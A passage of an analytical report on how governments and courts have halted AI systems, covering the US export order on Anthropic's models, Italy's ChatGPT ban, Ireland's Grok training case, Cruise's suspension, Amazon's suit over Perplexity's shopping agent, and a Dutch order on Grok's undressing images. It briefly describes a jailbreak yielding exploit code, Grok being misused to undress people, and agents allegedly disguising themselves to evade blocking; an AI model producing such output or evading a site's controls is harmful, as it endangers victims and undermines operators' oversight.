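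Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. In its statement of June 12, it said the government had offered only spoken evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and repair its flaws, which were minor and already known. On June 30 the company added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how someone could exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If these tests are right, a Chinese intelligence service gained nothing from this jailbreak that it could not get from a Chinese model.

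The tests come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. But it named the models, so outsiders with access to the report could repeat the comparison. Nobody outside the government can check the evaluation that Kessler described. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That would be odd if the same center had judged the old safeguards too weak for release, although a model can be so dangerous that even strong safeguards are not enough.

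Anthropic and the government may have been answering different questions. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability, regardless of who else has it. Anthropic argued about what the jailbreak had added. An administration official, quoted by Nolan from Axios, spoke of Mythos's level of ability, which in his view no other model on the market exceeded. On that view, a small gap in the safeguards matters because a larger one may follow. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that broadly defeats its safeguards. Hoefer adds that a government cannot take back an ability that has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

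This is a serious argument for acting on incomplete evidence, but it would have applied equally on June 9, before anyone had reported a jailbreak. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, officials had already accepted the risk of the underlying model, and the only new information was the Amazon report. Whether that report justified the order then depends on the comparison with other models, and Anthropic has produced the better evidence on that point.

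Some commentators suspected a different motive for the order, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a separate dispute. Sacks denied any connection.

### The conditions for coming back

Lutnick's letter had no expiry date. It imposed the license requirement "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* explained that the requirement would last until the bureau sent another letter changing or withdrawing it. The halt was therefore temporary only in the loose sense, like Malaysia's block on Grok.

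In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a license but not what would qualify it for one. Elsewhere, officials gave different answers. Sacks wanted the company to fix the jailbreak. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks and was outside Anthropic's control.

On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, Ted Lieu, Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the evidence behind the order, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether the department had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. Four of the questions asked what criteria would end the license requirement or restore public access, what would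 be needed to get a license, how long each decision would take, and who would make it. The members requested answers by June 26.

On that day Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for the organizations on his list, without describing the safeguards. He kept the power to change the list at any time. The remaining restrictions again had no end date.

In his letter of June 30, he said Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. He also kept the power to restore the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

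Besides making these promises, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. According to the company, it stops the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. It sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and it also blocks more harmless requests from programmers than before. Blocking one known technique is limited evidence that the classifier will block the next one, just as the bank's agent proved little by rejecting the forty invoices it had already seen.

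Anthropic's commitments go well beyond fixing the fault that prompted the order. The company also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable future models, staff to work with them, and computing power for their research. These promises may be worth having, but Fable 5 did not need them to be safe from the Amazon technique. An authority that can keep a product offline with no deadline is in a strong position to ask for other things, and the company has little reason to dispute each request while its customers wait.

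The commitments also have no end point. A test can show whether a classifier blocks a technique, but it is much less clear when a company has failed to "work with" the government. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), points out that Lutnick set no criteria for bringing the controls back and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. (The firm had represented a customer that sued over the order, so it is not neutral.) Only the department can revise the arrangement, and it can revise any part of it. Anthropic says it accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and open process. Members of Congress have since drafted bills on emergency shutdowns.

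### The lawsuit and the limits on review

A company that objects to a federal agency's order normally relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or that the agency has not properly explained. Section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act, in the text on govinfo, exempts almost all of the department's export control work from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its chapter on judicial review. It also removes the usual duty to consult the public before making a rule.

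American courts have long heard claims that an official acted wholly outside the powers Congress granted, or violated the Constitution, even where the ordinary procedure is unavailable. Such claims are much harder to win. A judge could have considered whether using a model is an export, since that concerns the limits of the department's power, but probably could not have reviewed the disagreement over how much the jailbreak mattered, because that concerns whether the department used its power sensibly.

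Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government on June 23 in the federal court in Washington, D.C. Anthropic itself did not sue. Legion had built its legal software on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other law allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued, among other things, that a model and its answers are informational materials. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it, The Next Web (2026) reported.

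Legion dropped the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying the suit had always been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The eighteen-day shutdown disrupted Legion's business but ended before a judge could decide whether it was lawful. In July, Kessler told the House committee that developers now know the bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary process.

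## Regulators' suspensions of ChatGPT, Grok training and Cruise robotaxis

Three earlier halts had a clearer legal basis than the Commerce Department's halt of Fable 5, which relied on export rules that Congress had not clearly written for chatbots. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT under its general power over personal data, and California suspended the permits of Cruise's robotaxis. In 2024, Ireland's regulator went to court over X's use of posts to train Grok. ChatGPT was back in Italy within a month, but Cruise never again ran a public service without human drivers.

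### Italy's order on ChatGPT

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. It governs the "processing" of this data, which covers almost anything a company can do with it, including collecting it, storing it and training a model on it. (The EU's later AI Act created separate powers over AI systems.) Each member country has an authority that enforces the GDPR, and Article 58(2) lists the orders these authorities can give. Point (f) allows them to impose a temporary or definitive limit on processing, up to a complete ban. The article sets no maximum length for a temporary limit and no condition for restarting, so the authority has to set both.

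Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power on March 30, 2023. Ten days earlier, a bug in ChatGPT had shown users the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. According to the Garante's later decision on the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), press reports of the bug prompted the inquiry, which then covered four broader faults. OpenAI did not properly tell people how it used their data, and it had no legal basis for training on that data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, though it offered the service only to people over 13.

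These faults had existed since ChatGPT's launch four months earlier, so it is harder to see why the Garante had to act that day. Its president signed the order alone, under a procedure for cases too urgent to wait for the four-member board. The lawyer Carlo Blengino objected, in a mailing-list message that Benedetto (2023) quoted, that the order gave no reasons for such extreme urgency.

An order that the president signs alone lapses unless the board confirms it within a month, as Il Foglio (2023) explained. The board ratified the ChatGPT order on April 8. The halt then had no expiry date and, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), was to last until ChatGPT complied with privacy law. The one-month limit therefore checked the president's power but did not protect OpenAI from a long halt once the board agreed with him.

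The order covered the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy, the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. The block matched the order only loosely, because users in Italy lost the whole service but users elsewhere could still ask ChatGPT about people in Italy. The model's weights also still reflected any Italian data that OpenAI had used in training. As with Fable 5, the company stopped what it could separate, in this case access by country.

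### What OpenAI did to return

OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on April 3, spoke with the board by video two days later, and asked it to lift the halt. On April 11 the board replied with nine conditions, set out in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had until April 30 to meet seven of them, and the halt would stop applying as soon as it did, without another decision by the board. OpenAI reported on April 28 that it had met all seven, and ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported the service's return that evening.

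| The Garante's condition | What OpenAI reported on April 28 |
|---|---|
| Publish a notice explaining to users and non-users how it trains on their data | It had published a privacy policy that covered training. |
| Let people object to its use of data about them that came from third parties | It had added a form for Europeans to object or ask for deletion. |
| Let people have false information about them corrected or, if that is technically impossible, deleted | It was still studying correction, but people could send requests by email or through the form. |
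| Show the notice to new users before they register and to existing users when they return | It had added links to the registration and log-in pages and a pop-up for existing users. |
| Stop using its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and rely on consent or legitimate interest | It had chosen legitimate interest. |
| Let users object to training on their own conversations | It had added an opt-out form. |
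| Ask users' ages and exclude minors on the basis of their answers | It turned away children under 13 and admitted those aged 13 to 17 who confirmed a parent's consent. |

Two of these answers did not fully meet the wording of their conditions. OpenAI had no working method of correction, and it admitted teenagers whom the age condition, read literally, excluded. OpenAI's reading of the age condition was defensible, because another condition, on a later age-verification system, allowed minors with parental consent. The Garante had kept the power to stop the service again if the changes were inadequate, but it acknowledged "the steps forward made by OpenAI", in a statement quoted by The Decoder, and continued its investigation.

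These conditions were easy to check, since most concerned notices and forms that anyone could find on OpenAI's website. But none required a change to the model. One reason for the halt was that ChatGPT gave false information about people, yet the conditions only gave those people a way to complain. To meet the condition on the legal basis for training, OpenAI only had to claim in April that it was relying on "legitimate interest". This basis allows a company to use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The Garante left it to its investigation to decide whether the claim was justified.

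The deadlines for the other two conditions came after ChatGPT's return, and OpenAI took longer to satisfy the Garante on both. For age verification, it proposed five methods on May 31 and chose an outside company, Yoti, on September 29. Yoti would check identity documents or estimate a user's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years.

The Garante had also required an information campaign on television, radio, newspapers and the internet by May 15, with content agreed in advance. OpenAI instead arranged a newspaper interview and printed notices in two papers without consulting the regulator, and it proposed a joint video. The Garante objected on May 18. In June it found that the revised plans fell short of its expectations and refused to let OpenAI use its logo. By then ChatGPT had been back for weeks, so OpenAI had less reason to hurry. The Garante could still fine OpenAI, because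 it had made seven of its nine conditions requirements for lifting the halt but had also issued all nine as binding orders under another part of Article 58.

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the Italian halt with producing a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age verification system within weeks, and argues that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily. It overstates the age verification, because in April ChatGPT only asked users how old they were. The argument is more persuasive for the notice and the opt-out, because OpenAI introduced both while ChatGPT was suspended in Italy and made the new forms available to people across Europe.

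### The fine and the court in Rome

The Garante finished its investigation on November 2, 2024, nineteen months after the halt. It found that OpenAI had broken several rules, including those on transparency, the legal basis for training and the protection of minors. OpenAI had also committed a violation by failing to carry out the 2023 information campaign. The Garante fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign.

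OpenAI challenged the decision before the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the civil court in Rome. Under Italian law, filing the challenge automatically suspended the order to run a campaign but not the fine, so OpenAI had to ask the judge to suspend the fine. She agreed in March 2025, on condition that a bank or insurer guaranteed the full amount.

A year later, on March 18, 2026, the judge annulled the whole decision because the Garante had lost the authority to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a main base in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, but Ireland's regulator recognized its Dublin subsidiary as one in February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before then. The judge ruled that the decision belonged to the regulator with authority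 at the time it was made, and that the case should have moved to Ireland. She did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, objects that the judge never explained how Ireland could gain authority over conduct that had ended before OpenAI had a base there. Italy can no longer punish that conduct, so if Ireland cannot either, nobody can. Unless a higher court revives the case, the four-week halt will have had more practical effect than the final decision.

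Under the judgment, regulators outside the company's base country can still order emergency halts in some cases. The judge noted that Article 66 of the GDPR lets them take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection. Each measure must state how long it will last, up to three months. If Italy stopped ChatGPT again on this basis, it would have to set an end date, which it did not do in 2023.

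### Ireland and the posts that trained Grok

X's European business is an Irish company, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads on its GDPR cases. In 2024 X was training Grok on its users' public posts. Silicon Republic's *DPC says X has paused processing EU user data after court order* (2024) reported that X had switched this on by default and that users who objected had to turn it off in the settings. After long discussions with X, the commission asked the Irish High Court to intervene.

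Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) used section 134 of the country's Data Protection Act. The commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) says that neither it nor any other lead authority in Europe had taken such a step before. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018), as published by the Law Reform Commission, the DPC can ask the High Court for an order when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, but it has to notify the company first. The judge can then make any order she considers appropriate, including one suspending the processing. In Italy, by contrast, the signature of the data protection authority's president had been enough to stop ChatGPT, and OpenAI first met the authority's board six days later.

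The case came before Ms. Justice Leonie Reynolds on August 8, 2024. She accepted that it was urgent because X had introduced safeguards only months after the training began and had not given them to all users at once. She did not have to order anything because X gave the court an undertaking, a formal promise that courts can enforce like an order. According to The Journal, X said it would stop the training at 10:30 the next morning and not resume before the case returned to court in September.

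The undertaking was very narrow. It stopped X from training its AI on public posts that it had processed between May 7 and August 1 from users in the EU and three neighboring countries. The social network and the Grok chatbot stayed online. Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data to train AI* reported that, before the agreement, X had claimed it might be unable to offer its service to Europeans if the commission won. The judge never had to test that claim. Giving up three months of posts harmed X much less than the outcome it had warned of, which probably made an agreement easier to reach.

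On September 4, X made the promise permanent, and the court struck out the case. X undertook that the posts "shall be deleted", The Journal reported. A measure meant to last a few weeks thus became final, although no court had decided whether training on the posts was lawful. The same day, the Data Protection Commission (2024) announced that it was asking the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's regulators, for an opinion on how the GDPR applies to AI training. The board adopted one that December.

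The halt kept X from using the posts again, but it may not have changed the existing version of Grok. The judge understood that X was already using the posts to train an early version of the model. Deleting a post does not remove what a model has learned from it, and the commission did not mention retraining in either of its two announcements.

In June 2024 the commission persuaded Meta to pause a plan to train language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. Because training had not started, the commission could still influence how Meta would use the posts. Meta resumed the plan in May 2025. By then, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, it had made its notices clearer, improved the ways to object, removed identifying details from the data, and added filters to the model's answers.

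The commission can order some suspensions without a judge. At the end of a full inquiry, it ordered TikTok to stop transferring Europeans' data to China and fined it €530 million. TikTok's appeal automatically put the fine on hold but left the suspension in force, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*. TikTok had to ask the court separately to stay the suspension, and the court agreed. Irish law therefore automatically pauses a fine during an appeal, when only money is at risk, but not an order meant to protect people in the meantime.

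### California's suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of October 2, 2023, another driver's car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard but ran her over before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, traveling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

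The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met with Cruise the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test cars without drivers, both with immediate effect.

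The department gave two reasons for suspending the public service. The car's attempt to pull over suggested that Cruise's vehicles could not respond safely to accidents involving pedestrians. Cruise had also misrepresented safety information by leaving out the car's second movement. The omission mattered apart from the injury because the department relied on companies' own recordings to judge whether their cars were safe.

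The car in the accident was part of Cruise's public service, so the department had to explain why it was stopping the driverless test cars too. Its second *Order of Suspension* (2023) argued that the test cars might have the same fault and posed an unreasonable risk until the department could assess them. This argument did not apply to cars with a safety driver, who can take over from behind the wheel. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) confirms that Cruise kept its permit to test those cars.

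This exception is a good example of the least restrictive measure. A safety driver could have stopped the car from pulling over, so the suspension removed the danger while letting Cruise test a repair on public roads.

Cruise had five days to request a hearing about its public service and 60 days to request one about its test permit. The DMV had to hold the public service hearing within 21 days of a request. Both suspensions would have stayed in effect during a challenge.

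The suspension had no end date. Both orders required Cruise to show that it had taken "appropriate action to correct the deficiencies that caused the suspension". The department said it had told Cruise what steps to take, but its statement did not list them. It would restore the permits only once Cruise had met the requirements to its satisfaction. The department's approval might not have been enough. San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) points out that the state's Public Utilities Commission has overlapping authority over robotaxis.

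Within days, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states as well. In November 2023 it recalled its fleet to change how the cars behave after a collision, and in 2024 it put some back on the road with human drivers. California never restored the suspended permits. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing increasing competition and the time and money the business would need to grow.

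Cruise was losing a great deal of money before the accident, and General Motors might have closed it even without the suspension. But the suspension stopped the driverless service while most of the costs continued, and Cruise could not tell General Motors when the service would return. A temporary halt can become permanent in this way without any authority deciding that it should.

### Comparing the restart conditions

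The three regulators differed greatly in how precisely they stated the conditions for resuming. OpenAI received a public list with a deadline. Cruise received a general requirement in public and a set of steps in private. X received no restart condition, and after September it could not resume because it had promised to delete the posts.

OpenAI's list helped ChatGPT return quickly, partly because most of it was easy to carry out. Writing a privacy notice is much easier than showing that a car will behave safely with a person trapped under it, so the speed of ChatGPT's return does not prove that a detailed list would have saved Cruise. A company can also do everything on a detailed list without fixing the original fault. ChatGPT, for example, could still give false information about people when it returned to Italy.

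California's broader wording avoided this problem, because Cruise had to correct the actual fault. But outsiders could not judge whether the department was asking too much or too little. The department could have published a test for the fault, such as staged collisions in which the car has to detect a dummy underneath it and stay still. Such a test would have been as easy to check as the Garante's list, though it could not have shown whether Cruise would be honest about the next accident. To address that, the department could have required Cruise to hand over complete recordings after every collision.

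Even precise conditions for lifting a suspension work only if the company is willing to meet them. In January 2025 the Garante limited the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek (Garante, 2026). OpenAI had begun negotiating within days of its own halt, but DeepSeek, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, failed to engage with the GDPR's requirements. The ban was still in force fourteen months later.

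## Court orders against particular AI behaviour

A company or charity that wants someone else's AI system stopped has to persuade a judge, because it cannot order a halt itself as the Garante did. In March 2026, judges issued three temporary orders about AI in less than three weeks. On March 9, a federal judge in California barred the AI company Perplexity from sending its shopping agent into Amazon customers' accounts. On March 26, a judge in Amsterdam barred Grok from undressing people in images without their consent. The same day, another judge in California stopped the US government from enforcing two directives against Anthropic.

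All three orders are interim relief, which applies while a case is undecided. Without it, a court may rule too late to matter. In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) points to the copyright suit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. By May 2026 the file had more than 1,300 entries and the trial court seemed far from a decision. Companies keep investing in the disputed technology in the meantime, which he argues makes it very hard for a judge to rule against them. He treats the preliminary injunction as an exception to this slowness.

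### How an American court orders a temporary halt

Suppose the bank in the invented case is American and its supervisor does nothing. A small firm whose account the agent is emptying sues the bank. The firm's fastest remedy is a temporary restraining order. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge issue one before hearing from the bank, if the firm swears to facts showing that it will otherwise suffer immediate and irreparable injury. Harm is irreparable if a later payment could not make up for it. The theft alone would probably not qualify, because the bank could repay the money, but the collapse of the firm might.

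A restraining order issued without hearing the other side lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it for the same period again for a good reason, or for longer if the restrained party agrees. Judges often schedule the next hearing in the restraining order itself. When federal agencies began laying off thousands of workers during a government shutdown in October 2025, for example, the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) halted the layoffs and set the timetable for a hearing on a longer order.

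That longer order is a preliminary injunction. It follows a hearing of both sides and normally lasts until the court decides the case. To get one, the firm must pass a test that the Supreme Court set out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). It must show that:

1. it is likely to win the case;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
3. the balance of hardship between the two sides favors it; and
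4. the order is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, lower courts had imposed a kind of conditional halt, ordering the Navy to switch off its sonar during training whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The Supreme Court lifted that condition. It held that a possibility of irreparable harm is not enough to justify a preliminary injunction, and that in any case the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to the animals. The Northern District of California has noted that federal judges in California apply essentially the same test to restraining orders.

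Rule 65 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the judge to describe the forbidden act in reasonable detail, without referring the reader to another document. If a bank's AI agent pays forged invoices because it fails to recognize them, an order "not to pay forged invoices" would be little use to the bank's engineers. They could implement an order to pay only recipients whom a member of staff has approved.

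The firm must usually post a bond, in an amount the judge sets, to cover the bank's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Without a bond, a wrongly restrained company generally cannot recover its losses. The federal government never has to post a bond when it asks for an injunction.

If the bank disobeys, the judge can hold it in contempt and impose fines that grow until it complies. The firm would need clear and convincing evidence of a violation. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court held that civil contempt is not appropriate if there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the order covered the conduct. A vague order is therefore hard to enforce, and so is a precise order that names the wrong thing, as happened with the drilling moratorium.

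An appeal by the bank would have no suspensive effect, so the bank would have to ask for a stay of the injunction. The test comes from *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a deportation case. The court considers whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it will win, whether it will suffer irreparable injury without the stay, whether a stay would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. The first two questions matter most. The Supreme Court also distinguished a stay, which temporarily suspends the force of an order or decision, from an injunction, which directs a person's conduct. An appeals court that needs time to read the papers can first grant an administrative stay, which may last only days.

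Either side can later ask the judge to change an injunction. The leading case is *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), in which a Boston sheriff had agreed to give each prisoner a separate cell and then received far more prisoners than planned. The Supreme Court held that a party seeking a change must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly, and that its proposal suits the change. *Rufo* concerned a court-approved settlement, but judges apply much the same approach to injunctions. If the bank's repaired agent passed the outside laboratory's test, that would count as a change in the facts. The cost of having staff approve payments would not, because everyone knew about it when the judge made the order.

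### Amazon and the Comet shopping agent

Perplexity launched Comet, a web browser, in July 2025. It includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. According to the appeals court's opinion on the injunction, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's own computer fetches the pages from Amazon.

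Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store. Blocking the agent was difficult because it looked to Amazon like a person shopping. A browser normally identifies itself to a website with a short piece of text called a user-agent string, and Amazon alleged that Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome even when the agent was in control. After further warnings, Amazon sued on November 4, 2025, and asked for a preliminary injunction the same day. It relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that punishes intentionally accessing a computer without authorization.

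Judge Maxine Chesney indicated that the case was close but granted the injunction four months later. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) reports that she held that a customer's permission was not enough to let Perplexity into an account once Amazon had refused. She found irreparable harm because Perplexity had made clear that it would continue unless a court stopped it.

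Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected computer systems, and from creating, using or taking over Amazon accounts for that purpose. She defined an AI agent as any program deployed through the Comet browser that can act "autonomously or semi-autonomously" on other companies' websites for a user. Perplexity could keep offering Comet, and its agent could still visit the rest of the web, including the parts of Amazon that don't require a password.

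This halt was narrow, but the definition could also cover a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout, since that browser acts partly by itself on another company's website. Perplexity later compared the Assistant to this feature of Safari, Apple's browser.

As part of the injunction, Chesney ordered Perplexity to destroy every copy of Amazon customers' data that it had obtained through the agent, including copies held by outside service providers. If Perplexity had complied, it could not have recovered the data even by winning its appeal.

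Perplexity asked for a $1 billion bond, based on its market value, but Chesney required none. She reasoned that the injunction did not threaten the whole company, or even its whole investment in Comet, and that she had too little information to estimate the loss from being denied access to Amazon accounts. The first point justified a much smaller bond than Perplexity wanted, but the second is a weaker reason for requiring no bond, because without one, Perplexity would bear any loss from a mistaken order in a case she considered close.

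She also refused to stay the injunction during the appeal, but delayed it by seven days so that Perplexity could seek a stay from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Perplexity appealed the next day. The Ninth Circuit granted an administrative stay, then a stay until it decided the appeal. Perplexity therefore seems never to have had to keep its agent out of Amazon's accounts.

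### Who acts when an agent shops

On August 4, 2026, a three-judge panel vacated (canceled) the injunction. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* calls this the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users may legally access online platforms.

The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that the Assistant is a tool and not a person, so either Perplexity or the user must have accessed Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court has described access as entering a computer system, and on the evidence before him Smith concluded that the user enters Amazon's system with the Assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and may send instructions, but he held that this alone is not entry.

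Amazon argued that the agent's actions belong to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers direct them. It relied on an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith replied that the Ninth Circuit had assumed access in that case and mostly discussed authorization. Perplexity cited a precedent about a browser extension that collected data from Facebook pages as people used them. Smith found that comparison imperfect too, because the Assistant appears to do more than collect data passively.

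Because there was no close precedent, he gave weight to the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favor. Amazon's reading of the law might also have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access.

Smith's account fits the path that the data takes, but it is less convincing about who controls the Assistant. A user who asks for a cheap kettle does not choose each click, and the instructions for navigating the site come from Perplexity. Smith left open whether Perplexity could control the Assistant in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers. He also limited the ruling to the technology described in the filings, so a software update that moved the browser from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers might change the answer.

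Whether the developer or the user is acting affects the reach of an injunction as well as liability, because an injunction binds people and companies. If the developer is acting, one order can stop an agent everywhere. If each user is acting, Amazon would have to either find a legal claim against the developer that does not depend on access or pursue its own customers.

Smith also disagreed with Chesney about harm. Amazon had said that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery method, but Smith considered this a vague threat to Amazon's reputation. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon. Smith also thought an injunction would limit consumers' choice and hold back a new technology.

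Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon's amended complaint of September 21 relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers' behaviour contradicted. The accusation matters because Smith's conclusion depended on what those servers did.

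Amazon has lost the injunction, but its lawsuit against Perplexity continues. At a hearing on November 20, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable, according to *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026). By December 1, the judge had dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

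Amazon has also blocked an AI agent without a court order. Smith had noted that his ruling did not affect Amazon's power to control access through its terms of service. In September, Meta launched Muse, an assistant that could shop on Amazon, and declined Amazon's request to remove the store from it. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of September 20. According to the notice customers saw, which Constantin quotes, an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. A website that can recognize an agent can stop it on its own pages faster than any court can. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing, so the block may last only as long as Amazon can detect it.

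### The Amsterdam order on Grok

xAI added image editing to Grok on December 29, 2025, and users could soon make it undress people in photographs. Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit group that combats online sexual abuse, decided that regulators were moving too slowly and sued, as Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch court orders X, Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content*, recounts. It used summary proceedings, in which a Dutch judge can give a provisional ruling without a full trial. The judge ruled less than three months after xAI had released the feature.

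xAI told the court that it had already taken measures against such images. Offlimits answered with a video, made shortly before the hearing, of Grok producing a nude image of a person. The court rejected xAI's claim, according to Al Jazeera's *Dutch court bans xAI's Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images*.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the order forbids generating or distributing sexual images that wholly or partly undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit permission. It also forbids making, distributing, offering or possessing sexual images of children in the Netherlands. Grok could still answer questions, write text and make other pictures.

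A further ban covers Grok's availability on X, but reports differ on when it applies. According to the Observatory, X may not offer Grok as long as anyone can still exploit it to produce the forbidden images. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) says the ban applies while the companies are in breach of the order. Under the first version, a single new jailbreak could be enough to keep Grok off X, even if xAI blocked almost every attempt. No developer can currently promise that nobody will ever get past its safeguards. The second version penalises a failure that has already happened, so a breach is easier to establish and the requirement is more reasonable.

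The Dutch judge protected only residents of the Netherlands, so xAI could in principle keep Grok's undressing function for everyone else. Offlimits, which won the case and has an interest in a broad reading, concludes that xAI may no longer offer the function anywhere in the world, because Grok doesn't check where victims live (Offlimits, 2026). This is probably right in practice, because the photograph and instruction Grok receives don't show where the person pictured lives, and xAI would need to identify every person in every photograph. The US order on Fable 5 also reached further than its wording, but it took away two entire models, while the Dutch order removes only one harmful function.

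Consent creates the same difficulty, because a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has agreed. xAI would have to either collect proof of consent or stop Grok from undressing real people altogether. A complete block would also affect the few users who had permission, but that seems a minor loss compared with the abuse it would prevent.

The penalty for violating the Dutch court's order on Grok is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, which is reached after 100 days. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) reports that the penalty applies separately to xAI and two companies behind X, which would make the maximum €30 million. A company that would rather pay than comply could therefore calculate the full cost in advance, and Offlimits would then have to return to court.

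### Anthropic's injunction against the Pentagon

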